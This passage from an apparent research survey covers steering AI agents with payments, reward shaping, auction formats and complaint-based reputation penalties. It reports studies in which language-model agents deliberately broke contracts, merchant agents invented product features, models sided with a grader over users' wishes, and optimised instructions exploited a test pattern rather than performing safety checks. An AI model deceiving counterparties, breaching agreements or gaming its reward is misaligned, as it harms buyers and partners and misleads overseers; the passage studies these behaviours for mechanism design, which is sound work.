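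The long run may take a very large number of rounds, though, because the proof uses $T^{2/3}$ rounds of a $T$-round run for each learning phase. Two agents with two actions each require four phases, which together take up 4% of a run of a million rounds. Ten such agents require 5,120 phases, which need a run of at least about 134 billion rounds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a leader can steer agents without learning the whole game. In the stag hunt it can, if it has some other reason to think that both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium and that the agents are better off there.

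### Reward shaping that keeps the equilibria

A developer that trains the agents can influence which equilibrium they reach without removing any of the others. The usual method is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced for a single agent. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

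$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the agent's reward when it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves.

Over a long run the additions cancel, apart from the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping can't change which policy is best. An ordinary bonus for reaching a state can change the best policy, because an agent may learn to leave the state and return repeatedly to collect the bonus.

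The same cancellation applies to each agent in a group. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that the shaping leaves every agent's best responses, and therefore the set of Nash equilibria, unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that any other form of shaping reward may change the equilibria of some game.

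Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one that starts with different estimates of how good each state is. Suppose the hunters have to walk to a forest before they can hunt stag, and the developer gives the forest a potential of 0.3. With no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that start at zero, a hunter's first walk to the forest raises its estimate of that choice by 0.03. It will go back more often early on, and if its partner does the same, they may discover that hunting stag together is worthwhile. If they don't meet, the hunter learns that it loses the 0.3 when it leaves, and the effect wears off.

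The shaping may also lead agents to a worse equilibrium. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that it can improve or worsen performance, depending on the setting and the potentials the developer picks. The guarantee also requires the shaping to use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* used 1.0 for the shaping and mostly 0.95 for the learning, and found little practical difference.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training, provided that each state's potential is taken from the moment the agent entered it. This lets the developer keep redirecting the agents' exploration. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result to train cooperating agents with potentials based on changing scores of each agent's contribution. *ARMS* (2026), another method for shaping rewards in groups of agents, is also designed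 to preserve the Nash equilibria and uses potential-based shaping as a benchmark.

Potential-based shaping can't remove an equilibrium, which limits how much it can help a leader steer other people's agents. If both hunters have settled on hare, hare is still each one's best response after any such shaping. The leader's promise to protect a lone stag hunter, by contrast, removes the hare equilibrium. A platform could charge and refund real money according to the shaping formula, but an agent that plans ahead would see that the amounts cancel and ignore them.

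### What the leader must observe and promise

A leader that steers with payments has to see which action each agent took and be able to pay agents individually. If a platform sees only that a hunt failed, it can't tell which agent hunted stag and which hunted hare. A leader that uses recommendations also has to record what it told each agent and keep each recommendation private from the other agents. To choose $\alpha$ in advance, the leader needs an upper bound on the agents' regret. Zhang, Farina and colleagues instead adjusted $\alpha$ in their experiments according to how far the agents still were from the target.

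A credible promise saves the leader money. If the hunters believe the leader will pay a lone stag hunter, both can switch to stag at once, and the leader never has to pay. If they learn only from experience, the leader has to pay until they learn, about 18 each in the example with Multiplicative Weights. A platform that has broken earlier promises should expect the higher cost. A second leader can also undermine the promise, for example by rewarding the same agents for hunting hare.

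The leader must also be able to afford its promises when an agent fails. Suppose 1,000 agents are on target and the rule above promises each of them 1.05 if any other agent departs. One crash then costs the leader about 1,049 that round, instead of the normal 50. If each agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each round, at least one fails in about 63% of rounds, and the average payment per agent rises from 0.05 to about 0.68. The extra 1 covers the worst loss that another agent's departure could cause. In a large system, one failure may hardly affect the other agents, in which case a leader that knows their payoffs can promise much less.

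## Whether payments change what language-model agents do

The methods in the earlier sections all assume that agents come to do more of whatever earns them more. Multiplicative Weights does this by design. A language model with fixed weights has no such rule, and it retains nothing between sessions unless somebody saves notes for it. If a platform credits 0.35 to a customer's account each time the customer's agent uses method B, the agent will carry on as before unless the payment somehow becomes an input to its decisions.

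One way a payment can change what an agent does is through the prompt, the text a model reads before it responds. The platform states its offer there, and the agent takes it into account when choosing, so the offer can have an effect within seconds. This works only if the agent treats the offer as credible and has some reason to weigh earnings, such as an instruction from its owner to keep costs down.

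A payment can also change what an agent does through later training, but only if the developer rewards the next version partly for the payments it collects. That version then learns to favour method B even when its prompt contains nothing about money. The change doesn't appear until the developer has trained the new version.

Finally, a payment can act through the agent's owner, who may change or drop the agent when earnings fall. This can happen even if the model has no information about the payment. GitHub's charge per token probably works mainly this way.

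The channel determines whether the follower is the model, the developer's training algorithm or the owner, and how long a round lasts. In the example with methods A and B, learning the agent's preference by paying it took 20,000 rounds. That many rounds would take more than 1,600 years if only the owner responds, after reading a monthly bill, or a little over two years if the owner's software reviews earnings every hour.

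### Promising a reward for good work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the prompt channel with rewards that matched the models' apparent preferences. They first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

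Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises.

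Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | Clear advantage, out of 28 pairs of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 10 |

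The 95% confidence interval for the promised outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small. The appeals show that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. After an appeal, for example, incident reports were about 66 words longer and proposed more concrete fixes.

The promised outcomes did have some effect on the models' entries. When winning would fund a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the result may reflect that training rather than a general sensitivity to outcomes.

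Promises of money did no better in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Offering pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect, and neither did asking the models to behave like human participants.

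This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the models couldn't have done much better. They already averaged 90% to 100% on four of the tasks. They did badly on others, scoring only 25% on Sudoku, but may have lacked the ability to do better. Belotti and colleagues had also set models with adjustable reasoning to a high level of effort and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for incentives to increase effort.

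*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports a similar null result from a smaller experiment, with 240 runs, two models and 60 tasks of the kind people give to personal assistants. Describing incentives in the prompt didn't detectably change how often the agents succeeded (p = 0.62).

Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Belotti and colleagues paid out any reward, and none of their models learned from earning one, so the experiments don't test the training or owner channels. They also measure whether a promise makes a model work harder at a single task, whereas most of the payments in this report are meant to change which of two actions an agent picks, such as getting the server agent to use method B, which doesn't require it to try harder.

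### Telling the agent what each choice pays

Stated payoffs can have a large effect when an agent can choose between actions and is instructed to pursue the payoff. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which each of two agents has to choose from its own set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee $k$ and give up a local job worth 0.35.

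In one version, a script plays the partner, so a check always leads to success for the team and skipping it always leads to failure. Team success is worth 1, and the agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. The check therefore pays for the agent when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k .$$

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent gains from making the check only if its share is more than 45%. If its share is 40%, the check still benefits the team but leaves the agent 0.05 worse off. Malenfant varied the fee and the share and recorded how often each model made the check.

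| Model | Check loses the agent 0.05 | Check breaks even | Check gains the agent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These models switch almost as sharply as the ideal best-responder of the earlier sections. Averaged over nine fees, the share at which Sol switched was within 0.013 of the prediction. When the check broke even, Opus always made it and Nemotron almost never did, so a leader can't count on both models to break ties in its favor.

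Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, made the check more than half the time at every setting. Fable made it in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by doing so. Both models always identified the better-paying option when asked, so Fable hadn't miscalculated. In its explanations, Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

A platform would hardly need to pay such an agent to check, but would have great difficulty using payments to make it stop. Opus is harder to characterise. It checked in 46.3% of all cases where checking lost it money, but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was 0.05, so it must have checked more often in some of the other losing cases. A leader that tested Opus only near the switching point would have missed this.

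The same model can also respond differently to a fee when the game changes slightly. When two copies of Fable played together without a script and only the fee varied, the model made the check in 55.6% of cases when it was free and never at a fee of 0.40. An operator that had seen only the scripted game would have expected the fee to make almost no difference.

Sol's behaviour in the unscripted game also departs from the usual prediction. If both agents check, each gets $0.65-k$, where $k$ is the fee. An agent that does its local job instead gets 0.50, so checking stops being a Nash equilibrium once the fee exceeds 0.15. Both agents are still better off if both check than if neither does, as long as the fee is below 0.30. Sol still checked 70% of the time at a fee of exactly 0.30, and its rate fell to 4.4% only at 0.40. Its behaviour therefore fits the pair's joint interest much better than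 the equilibrium. Although Sol followed its own payoff almost perfectly against a script, a leader can't assume it will do the same against another agent.

Stated payoffs can also encourage unwanted behaviour. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) told three models to maximise their utility while carrying out 11-week supply contracts. Nothing enforced the contracts, and the other party was a program that complied for as long as the model did.

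The models broke their contracts with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It usually withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, and earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a customer that kept its promises. Making contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce breaches, and a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

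Telling the models not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The models generally earned less as a result. So a consequence that existed only in the prompt did affect behaviour, unlike the promised donations and pay. It isn't clear whether the models were protecting their future earnings or took the prompt as a hint about how to behave.

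The instruction to pursue the payoff probably explains the contrast with the earlier null results. It makes the offer relevant because the offer changes which action carries out the instruction. An operator dealing with other people's agents doesn't write their instructions. A discount for method B may change an agent's choice at once if its owner has told it to minimise the bill, but the agent may have no reason to consider the discount if the owner has only asked for the job to be finished by noon.

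### How the platform presents the rule

Even when a payment influences an agent, the agent can respond badly because it has misunderstood the rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do, because a lower bid can lose you a profitable purchase but can't reduce the price you pay.

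The researchers chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these older models still made mistakes. On items worth up to $49, all four bid too little on average, by $0.50 for Claude and up to $5.30 for Gemma. The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to leave some profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

The agents bid better when the same auction was run as a rising clock, where they only had to decide at each price whether to stay in. Gemma's average shortfall dropped from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50, although the payment rule hadn't changed.

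Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and added text to the rules. They measured the average distance between the bid and the item's value, and searched for relevant phrases in the short plans the models wrote before bidding.

| Added text | Average error before and after | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of winning and losing, laid out as two paths | $3.20 to $1.29 | Hardly changed |
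| A note that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 to $1.95 | None of 600 plans repeated the point |
| A request to consider the worst case | $3.24 to $3.07 | Talk of worst cases rose from 2% to 43% |
| A request to think about the other bidders | $3.16 to $3.93 | Talk of opponents rose from 28% to 43% |

The change in bids after the worst-case request is too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for each of the two improvements is reasonably strong on its own, but it falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for all 20 texts the researchers tried. More capable models already bid close to the items' value, so they have less to gain from such help.

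A leader trying to learn what agents want can mistake a misunderstanding for a preference. An operator that auctioned server time and assumed Gemma bid what the time was worth to its owner would underestimate that value by about $5. Asking the agent to explain its bids wouldn't reliably reveal the misunderstanding, because the explanations and the bids often changed independently. The operator would learn more by running both formats and comparing the bids.

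### Preferences that depend on the prompt

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that the same model can reverse its ranking of two outcomes when the prompt changes. Guo claims to prove that this defeats Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, a family that includes the second-price auction. In these auctions, each bidder pays for the loss its presence causes the others, which normally makes honest bidding the best strategy.

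The proof contains a sign error. With the standard payment, bidder 1 ends up with

$$u_1=v_1(a)+\sum_{j\ne 1}v_j(a)-h ,$$

where $a$ is the outcome, $v_j(a)$ is its value to bidder $j$, and $h$ doesn't depend on bidder 1's report. The auction picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. If bidder 1 reports honestly, the auction is therefore maximising the first two terms on its behalf, and no other report can do better. Guo's formula has the payment the wrong way round. In a second-price auction, the winner would receive the rival's bid instead of paying it, so overbidding would naturally be attractive.

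Suppose an agent values an hour of server time at 5 under one prompt and 3 under another, and a rival bids 4. Under the first prompt, the agent gains 1 by bidding 5, because it wins the hour and pays the rival's bid of 4, but it gains nothing by bidding 3. Under the second prompt, it gains nothing by bidding 3 and would lose 1 by bidding 5. The agent does best by bidding the value it has at the time, so it has no reason to lie. But if the hour is worth only 3 to its owner and a carelessly worded prompt makes the agent act as if it were worth 5, the hour will go to the wrong customer, and the auction can't correct that.

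Preferences that depend on the prompt cause more trouble for a leader that tries to learn them. Suppose the server agent's preference for method A, $D$, is 0.3 under half of its owner's prompts and 0.6 under the other half, and the platform can't see the prompts. Suppose also that an offer of 0.3 is enough in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The leader then earns 0.35 on average if it always offers 0.3, and 0.40 if it always offers 0.6. It would earn 0.55 if it could see the prompts.

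The procedure that lowers the payment for whatever the agent does would mislead here. When the payment for B exceeds the payment for A by 0.3 to 0.6, the agent uses each method about half the time, so the difference drifts within that range with no tendency toward either end. If the prompts arrive in random order, the estimate will end up near 0.45, which isn't the agent's preference under either prompt. An offer based on that estimate would succeed only half the time.

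It is unclear how common such reversals are. Guo estimates that they contributed only 1.5% to 3.1% to mistakes by four older models in a set of simple games. Failures to find the best move, even when it required little planning, contributed 11% to 19%. But Fable reacted differently to the same fee in Malenfant's two games, which suggests that context can sometimes matter much more. The thesis recommends formats like the rising clock, where an agent can see that honesty is safe without working through what the others might do. These formats seem to help models that misunderstand the rules, but they can't make an agent's preferences the same under every prompt.

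### When developers and owners respond

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence on the training channel. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

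This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whoever scores it, which is roughly what incentive theory requires. But a platform usually doesn't score the agent. If a charge never enters the developer's reward, training doesn't reward the agent for avoiding it, and the agent may become more attentive to someone else's wishes.

Owners can respond without any training. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider an owner that receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of its agent's answers and secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to spend. If the model uses $x$ tokens per question, the owner earns

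$$\alpha M\left(1-e^{-k(x-b)}\right)-cx .$$

Here $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach, $b$ is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right, $k$ is how quickly its accuracy then rises, and $c$ is the cost of a token. The customer sees only the accuracy.

They fitted the formula to small open models answering mathematics questions. One comparison is between a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which reaches 50% accuracy at best, and a 3-billion-parameter one, which reaches 82% but costs four times as much per token. The fitted values imply that with a share of 20%, the owner earns 6.2 per question from the small model and 2.9 from the large one. With a share of 50%, it earns 20.3 from the small model and 23.6 from the large one. The owner should switch to the larger model at a share of about 37%.

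A simple trial-and-error algorithm played the owner, choosing a model and a number of tokens in each of 2,000 rounds and observing its earnings. It learned to switch models at 41%, and in most other comparisons it was also within 10% to 15% of the prediction. A second algorithm, playing the customer, then learned to offer a share close to the best one. No language model learned anything in this experiment. Payments can therefore change the quality of an agent's work even if its model does not respond to them, because a badly paid owner can replace the model without telling the customer.

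Sreenivas and Larson also put three larger language models in the role of the owner, prompting them to maximise profit and showing them the results of their last 20 decisions. All three chose the more capable model more often as their share rose, but they switched less sharply than the algorithm and spent too few tokens. A leader that assumed they would respond optimally would therefore have overestimated the quality it would get.

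An owner can also improve the agent's instructions. In Malenfant's experiments, a method called GEPA does this automatically. The model reviews records of past games with their scores and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score well. With these instructions, Muse's team succeeded in 100% of games, up from 22.2%. But its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The new instructions relied on a pattern that was not in any prompt. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so Muse no longer had to pay for checks. When Malenfant kept the new instructions fixed and made the unsafe option unrelated to the visible values, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under its original instructions. When the unsafe option had the lowest value, the rate fell to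 zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions.

A platform that pays for safe results in the hope of getting careful checking faces the same risk. The owner's improvements will look successful for a while. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% with each of three sets of instructions, so the platform couldn't have told them apart by their success rate. Only one set relied on checks, and it kept working when the pattern changed. The other two failed as Muse's did.

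To fix this, Malenfant rewards a check only when it makes a difference. The method, called CREDIT, replays each game with the same visible text but different unsafe options. An agent gets credit only if it makes the check in every version and does better each time than it would have without checking. No rule based on the visible text can succeed in all of them. Instructions found this way led Muse and Opus to make the checks and use the results, whatever the pattern. Several smaller models made the checks but often did not use the results.

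An outside platform usually can't rerun a customer's agent in this way. But it can vary the test cases so that no visible feature reveals the answer, and pay for results on those cases.

### Measuring an agent's response first

Because models respond so differently, Su proposes measuring an agent's incentive elasticity before relying on an incentive. This is the percentage change in the agent's return divided by the percentage change in whatever the leader adjusts, such as a payment or the amount of checking. The return is the value of the agent's successful work divided by what that work costs. The leader has to change one thing at a time and assign the change at random, because otherwise a difference in the agent's tasks could look like a response to the change.

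Su's definition measures responsiveness by changes in return, which don't reliably show whether the agent changed its behaviour. More checking costs money, so it lowers the return even if the agent ignores it, and the definition would still class that agent as responsive. An agent could also change its behaviour completely while value and cost rose in the same proportion, and its measured elasticity would be zero. A leader that wants to steer behaviour should measure the behaviour itself, for example how often the agent uses method B.

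The same problem affects the positive result in Su's experiment with real models. A policy that adjusted the agents' resources, which in Su's framework include the model and the length of its reasoning, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. This shows that resources help, whether or not the agents want them. But the policy cost 4.8 times as much, so the return fell by about 65%. Spending that much more can raise the return only if the agent would otherwise succeed less than 21% of the time. Su also reports that a full system of budgets, reviews and bonuses more than doubled the return in a simulation, but the simulated agents respond to incentives because Su programmed them to.

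Even a well-chosen elasticity applies only near the payment at which the leader measured it. For the server agent that chooses with some randomness, with $D=0.3$ and $\tau=0.05$, raising the offer from 0.30 to 0.33 increases its use of method B from 50% to about 65%, an elasticity of 2.9. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.44 increases use from 88% to 94%, an elasticity of 0.7. For an agent that switches sharply, like Sol in the scripted game, the elasticity is zero almost everywhere and very large around the payment where it switches. Elasticity is also undefined for an agent's first payment, since there is no percentage increase from zero. Trying a range of payments, as Malenfant did, avoids these difficulties and shows where the agent switches.

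The test also has to suit the channel through which a payment might work. If a platform varies its offer at random from one request to the next, it can detect whether the agent responds to what it reads, but not whether the owner responds, because the owner sees only the average on the bill. For that, the platform has to keep a customer on the same offer for several billing periods and compare it with similar customers on other offers. An effect through training may not appear until the developer releases a new version, and by then the platform has to repeat its earlier measurements anyway.

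## Setting penalties when only complaints or prices are visible

A platform can measure how agents respond to an incentive only if it can observe the behaviour the incentive targets. It can count requests, but it can't easily tell whether a seller's agent has described a product truthfully, because only the seller knows. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2027, first version 2026) design a penalty for this situation. Their platform sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken, and uses them to set each seller's star rating.

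### Merchants that invent product features

Yang and colleagues built a test market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant is a language model that is given its rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, then writes a listing for the product. Any claim it adds counts as invented if the full catalogue record doesn't support it. The merchants ran on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two closed ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

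Merchants under pressure to compete still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when given a fixed instruction to be honest. Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings on merchants ordered to beat their rivals, and the rates ranged from 43% to 93%. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation made a large difference, and only on the closed models, where fabrication fell to 48% and 43%.

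These prompts gave the merchants conflicting orders. One version made beating competitors the merchant's "ONLY objective", and another included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers." The rates therefore show which order the models obeyed, and are weaker evidence of how often a merchant with ordinary instructions would lie. But an owner who badly wanted sales could write such a prompt, and the platform wouldn't see it.

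Language-model shoppers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

### From complaints to a penalty

Let $f_t$ be the share of a merchant's added claims that are false in round $t$, and let $r_t$ be its reputation, a number from 0 to 1 that the platform displays as $5r_t$ stars. The harm is $H_t=b(r_t)f_t$, where $b$ rises with reputation because a trusted seller reaches more buyers. The platform sees neither $f_t$ nor $H_t$. It sees only the complaint rate

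$$D_t=p_{\text{false}}+\bigl(p_{\text{det}}(r_t)-p_{\text{false}}\bigr)H_t+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $p_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains, $p_{\text{false}}$ is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Reputation recovers at a natural rate $\rho$ and falls by the penalty $P$:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\rho(1-r_t)-P(r_t,D_t),$$

with the result kept between 0 and 1.

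The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, $P=cD_t$. It punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints, so that their reputation settles near $1-c\,p_{\text{false}}/\rho$ instead of 1. It is also too lenient on the sellers that buyers trust most, because buyers question those sellers' claims less and so complain less when misled. Yang and colleagues address both problems with

$$P(r_t,D_t)=c\,(1+\lambda r_t)\max(0,\,D_t-\tau).$$

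Complaints within the tolerance band $\tau$ cost the seller nothing. Above it, the penalty is more severe for sellers with better reputations.

To set $\tau$, the platform estimates an honest seller's complaint rate and adds a margin $m$, so $\tau=(1+m)\,p_{\text{false}}$. In the test market, 5% of satisfied buyers complain, so a 50% margin gives a band of $\tau=0.075$. A platform that doesn't know the 5% can use a figure near the low end of complaint rates across all its sellers. This works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. In a market full of merchants like the ones in these tests, even the lowest complaint rates might come from liars, and the platform would then set the band too high.

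The slope $\lambda$ depends on how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers:

$$\lambda=\frac{p_{\text{det}}(0)}{p_{\text{det}}(1)}-1 .$$

Yang and colleagues use about 3.6, which means a buyer misled by a seller with no stars is 4.6 times as likely to complain as one misled by a five-star seller. The platform can't estimate this ratio from complaints, because it never learns which buyers a seller misled. It has to assume a value or audit some sales. A grid search over $\tau$ and $\lambda$ in the simulation supported both settings, but the simulation contained the same assumption about complaints. The platform chooses the overall strength $c$ by weighing deterrence against the risk to honest sellers.

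### One round for two sellers

Suppose an honest seller and a dishonest one both start with four stars, so $r=0.8$, and 60% of the dishonest seller's added claims are false. For illustration, take $c=1$, $\rho=0.3$ and $b=1$, with 35% of misled buyers complaining at this reputation and no random noise.

The honest seller's complaint rate is 5%, which is inside the band, so the seller receives no penalty and its reputation recovers from 0.80 to 0.86. The dishonest seller's complaint rate is $0.05+(0.35-0.05)\times0.6=0.23$, which exceeds the band by 0.155. The severity factor is $1+3.6\times0.8=3.88$, so the penalty is 0.60 and the seller's reputation drops to 0.26.

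| | Honest seller | Dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 5% | 23% |
| Stars before the round | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stars after, with the band and slope | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Stars after, with a flat penalty of $3D_t$ | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The flat penalty deters the liar about equally well, but it also takes almost half a star from the honest seller, whose rating would eventually settle at 2.5.

Random noise matters more for small sellers. An honest seller with 1,000 buyers would almost never see its complaint rate rise from 5% to above 7.5% by chance. With only 20 buyers, two mistaken complaints are enough to exceed 7.5%, and at least two occur in about 26% of rounds. A platform could widen the band for small sellers or wait until it has seen more of their sales.

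### Protecting buyers from a seller that keeps lying

In the simulated market, honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under Yang and colleagues' new penalty. They kept 96% under each of three established reputation rules, 91% under a flat penalty with $c=3$, and 89% under the new penalty without its band. The full penalty also scored best on all four models on a welfare measure that counts both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

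A rating penalty can protect buyers even if the seller's agent never reacts to it. Suppose sales are proportional to stars. The dishonest seller in the example then sells about 70% less at 1.3 stars than it would have at 4.3, so it misleads about 70% fewer buyers with the same listing. The platform doesn't need to know anything about the agent, but buyers do need a more honest seller to switch to. If every rival lies as much, all the ratings fall together, and buyers still have only false listings to choose from.

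The welfare results don't show how large this effect is on its own, because every merchant in that comparison also received a note that changed its behaviour.

### The note in the merchant's prompt

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test of whether the penalty makes merchants lie less. They compared four versions of the market, each with 30 merchants over six rounds.

| Version | Do complaints lower the rating? | Text added to the merchant's prompt |
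|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Placebo |
| C | Yes | Placebo |
| D | Yes | Reflection note |

The reflection note appears only after a merchant's reputation has fallen. The placebo note is about as long and appears in the same rounds, but it only prompts the merchant to review how it organises and words its listings.

The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. Fabrication was almost the same in versions B and C, even though merchants in C could see their ratings fall and had been told in their instructions that sales depended on reputation. The placebo had no real effect either. Fabrication fell sharply only in version D, where it was lower than in version B by 0.57 and 0.62 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the two open models and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the closed ones.

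These figures come from a note that stays in the prompt after the merchant's reputation first drops. When the note appeared only in the round after each drop, merchants became honest, recovered their ratings, and then started inventing features again. The lasting note kept fabrication steady at 0.20 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma.

The experiment doesn't establish that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. Yang and colleagues conclude this because the merchants lied when it didn't reduce their sales and stopped when it did. But the merchants may have just obeyed the note, which never mentions honesty but tells the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and orders it to reverse the change. To find out, the researchers would have to give the same note to merchants whose ratings hadn't fallen, and none of the four versions does this.

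The merchants' stated reasons don't settle the question. In 62% to 80% of their explanations, merchants who received the note blamed a fall in ratings or sales on a claim they had added, but they had just read in the note that one of their changes was responsible. Another group instead saw the rule in every prompt, including how false claims led to complaints and lost sales. They gave the same kind of explanation 27% to 69% of the time, yet their fabrication stayed near 0.5. As with the promised rewards in the previous section, describing a consequence had little effect.

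A platform may be unable to add the note. It could send a similar message whenever it reports a new rating, but the agent's owner decides whether that message reaches the model and how the model should treat it. A developer who worries about outsiders manipulating the agent will want it to ignore instructions from other companies. The owner could add the note itself, and the penalty gives it a financial reason to do so if honest listings earn more in the long run. The experiment doesn't test whether owners would respond this way.

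### Exploiting the tolerance band

A tolerance band lets a careful liar invent a few features without penalty. Yang and colleagues told merchants to stay just inside the band but did not reveal its size. The merchants far overshot it, with fabrication rates of 0.47 to 0.77. Their ratings collapsed as a result, and consumer harm was 0.24 to 0.35. A merchant that lied exactly up to the edge would have escaped any penalty and caused harm of only 0.023.

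These merchants had only a few rounds and no tool for finding the edge. An owner with many listings could write a program that adds false claims one at a time until the rating drops, so the limit for a perfect liar is the safer guide. With $b=1$ and no random noise, setting the complaint rate equal to the band gives

$$p_{\text{false}}+(p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}})f=(1+m)\,p_{\text{false}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
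f=\frac{m\,p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}}}.$$

If 90% of misled buyers complain, the liar can make about 3% of its added claims false without penalty. If only 30% complain, it can make 10% false. If 7.5% or fewer complain, their complaints stay within the tolerated noise, and all of the added claims can be false.

This calculation uses a single complaint rate for all misled buyers, although the penalty's slope assumes that they complain much less about trusted sellers. If 90% of misled buyers complain about a seller with no stars, only about 20% complain about a five-star seller, which could then make 17% of its added claims false without losing a star. If 30% complain about a seller with no stars, only 6.5% complain about a five-star seller. That rate is below the band, so the five-star seller could make all its added claims false without a penalty. The extra severity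 for trusted sellers doesn't help here, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. A platform worried about its most trusted sellers would do better to narrow the band for them or check some of their products itself.

### Sellers that stop competing

A platform sees exact prices but usually doesn't know what the products cost to make. A high price may reflect a high cost, or it may mean that sellers have stopped competing. Pricing programs can stop competing without communicating with each other.

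The standard demonstration uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of each price's estimated value after each combination of recent prices, and increasingly chooses the price with the highest value. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers. On average, prices ended up 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

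*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) trains a platform to prevent collusion by deciding which sellers to display. A hidden seller sells nothing, so hiding works as a penalty. The platform sets a price cap, which may depend on the prices the sellers have just posted, and displays every seller at or below it.

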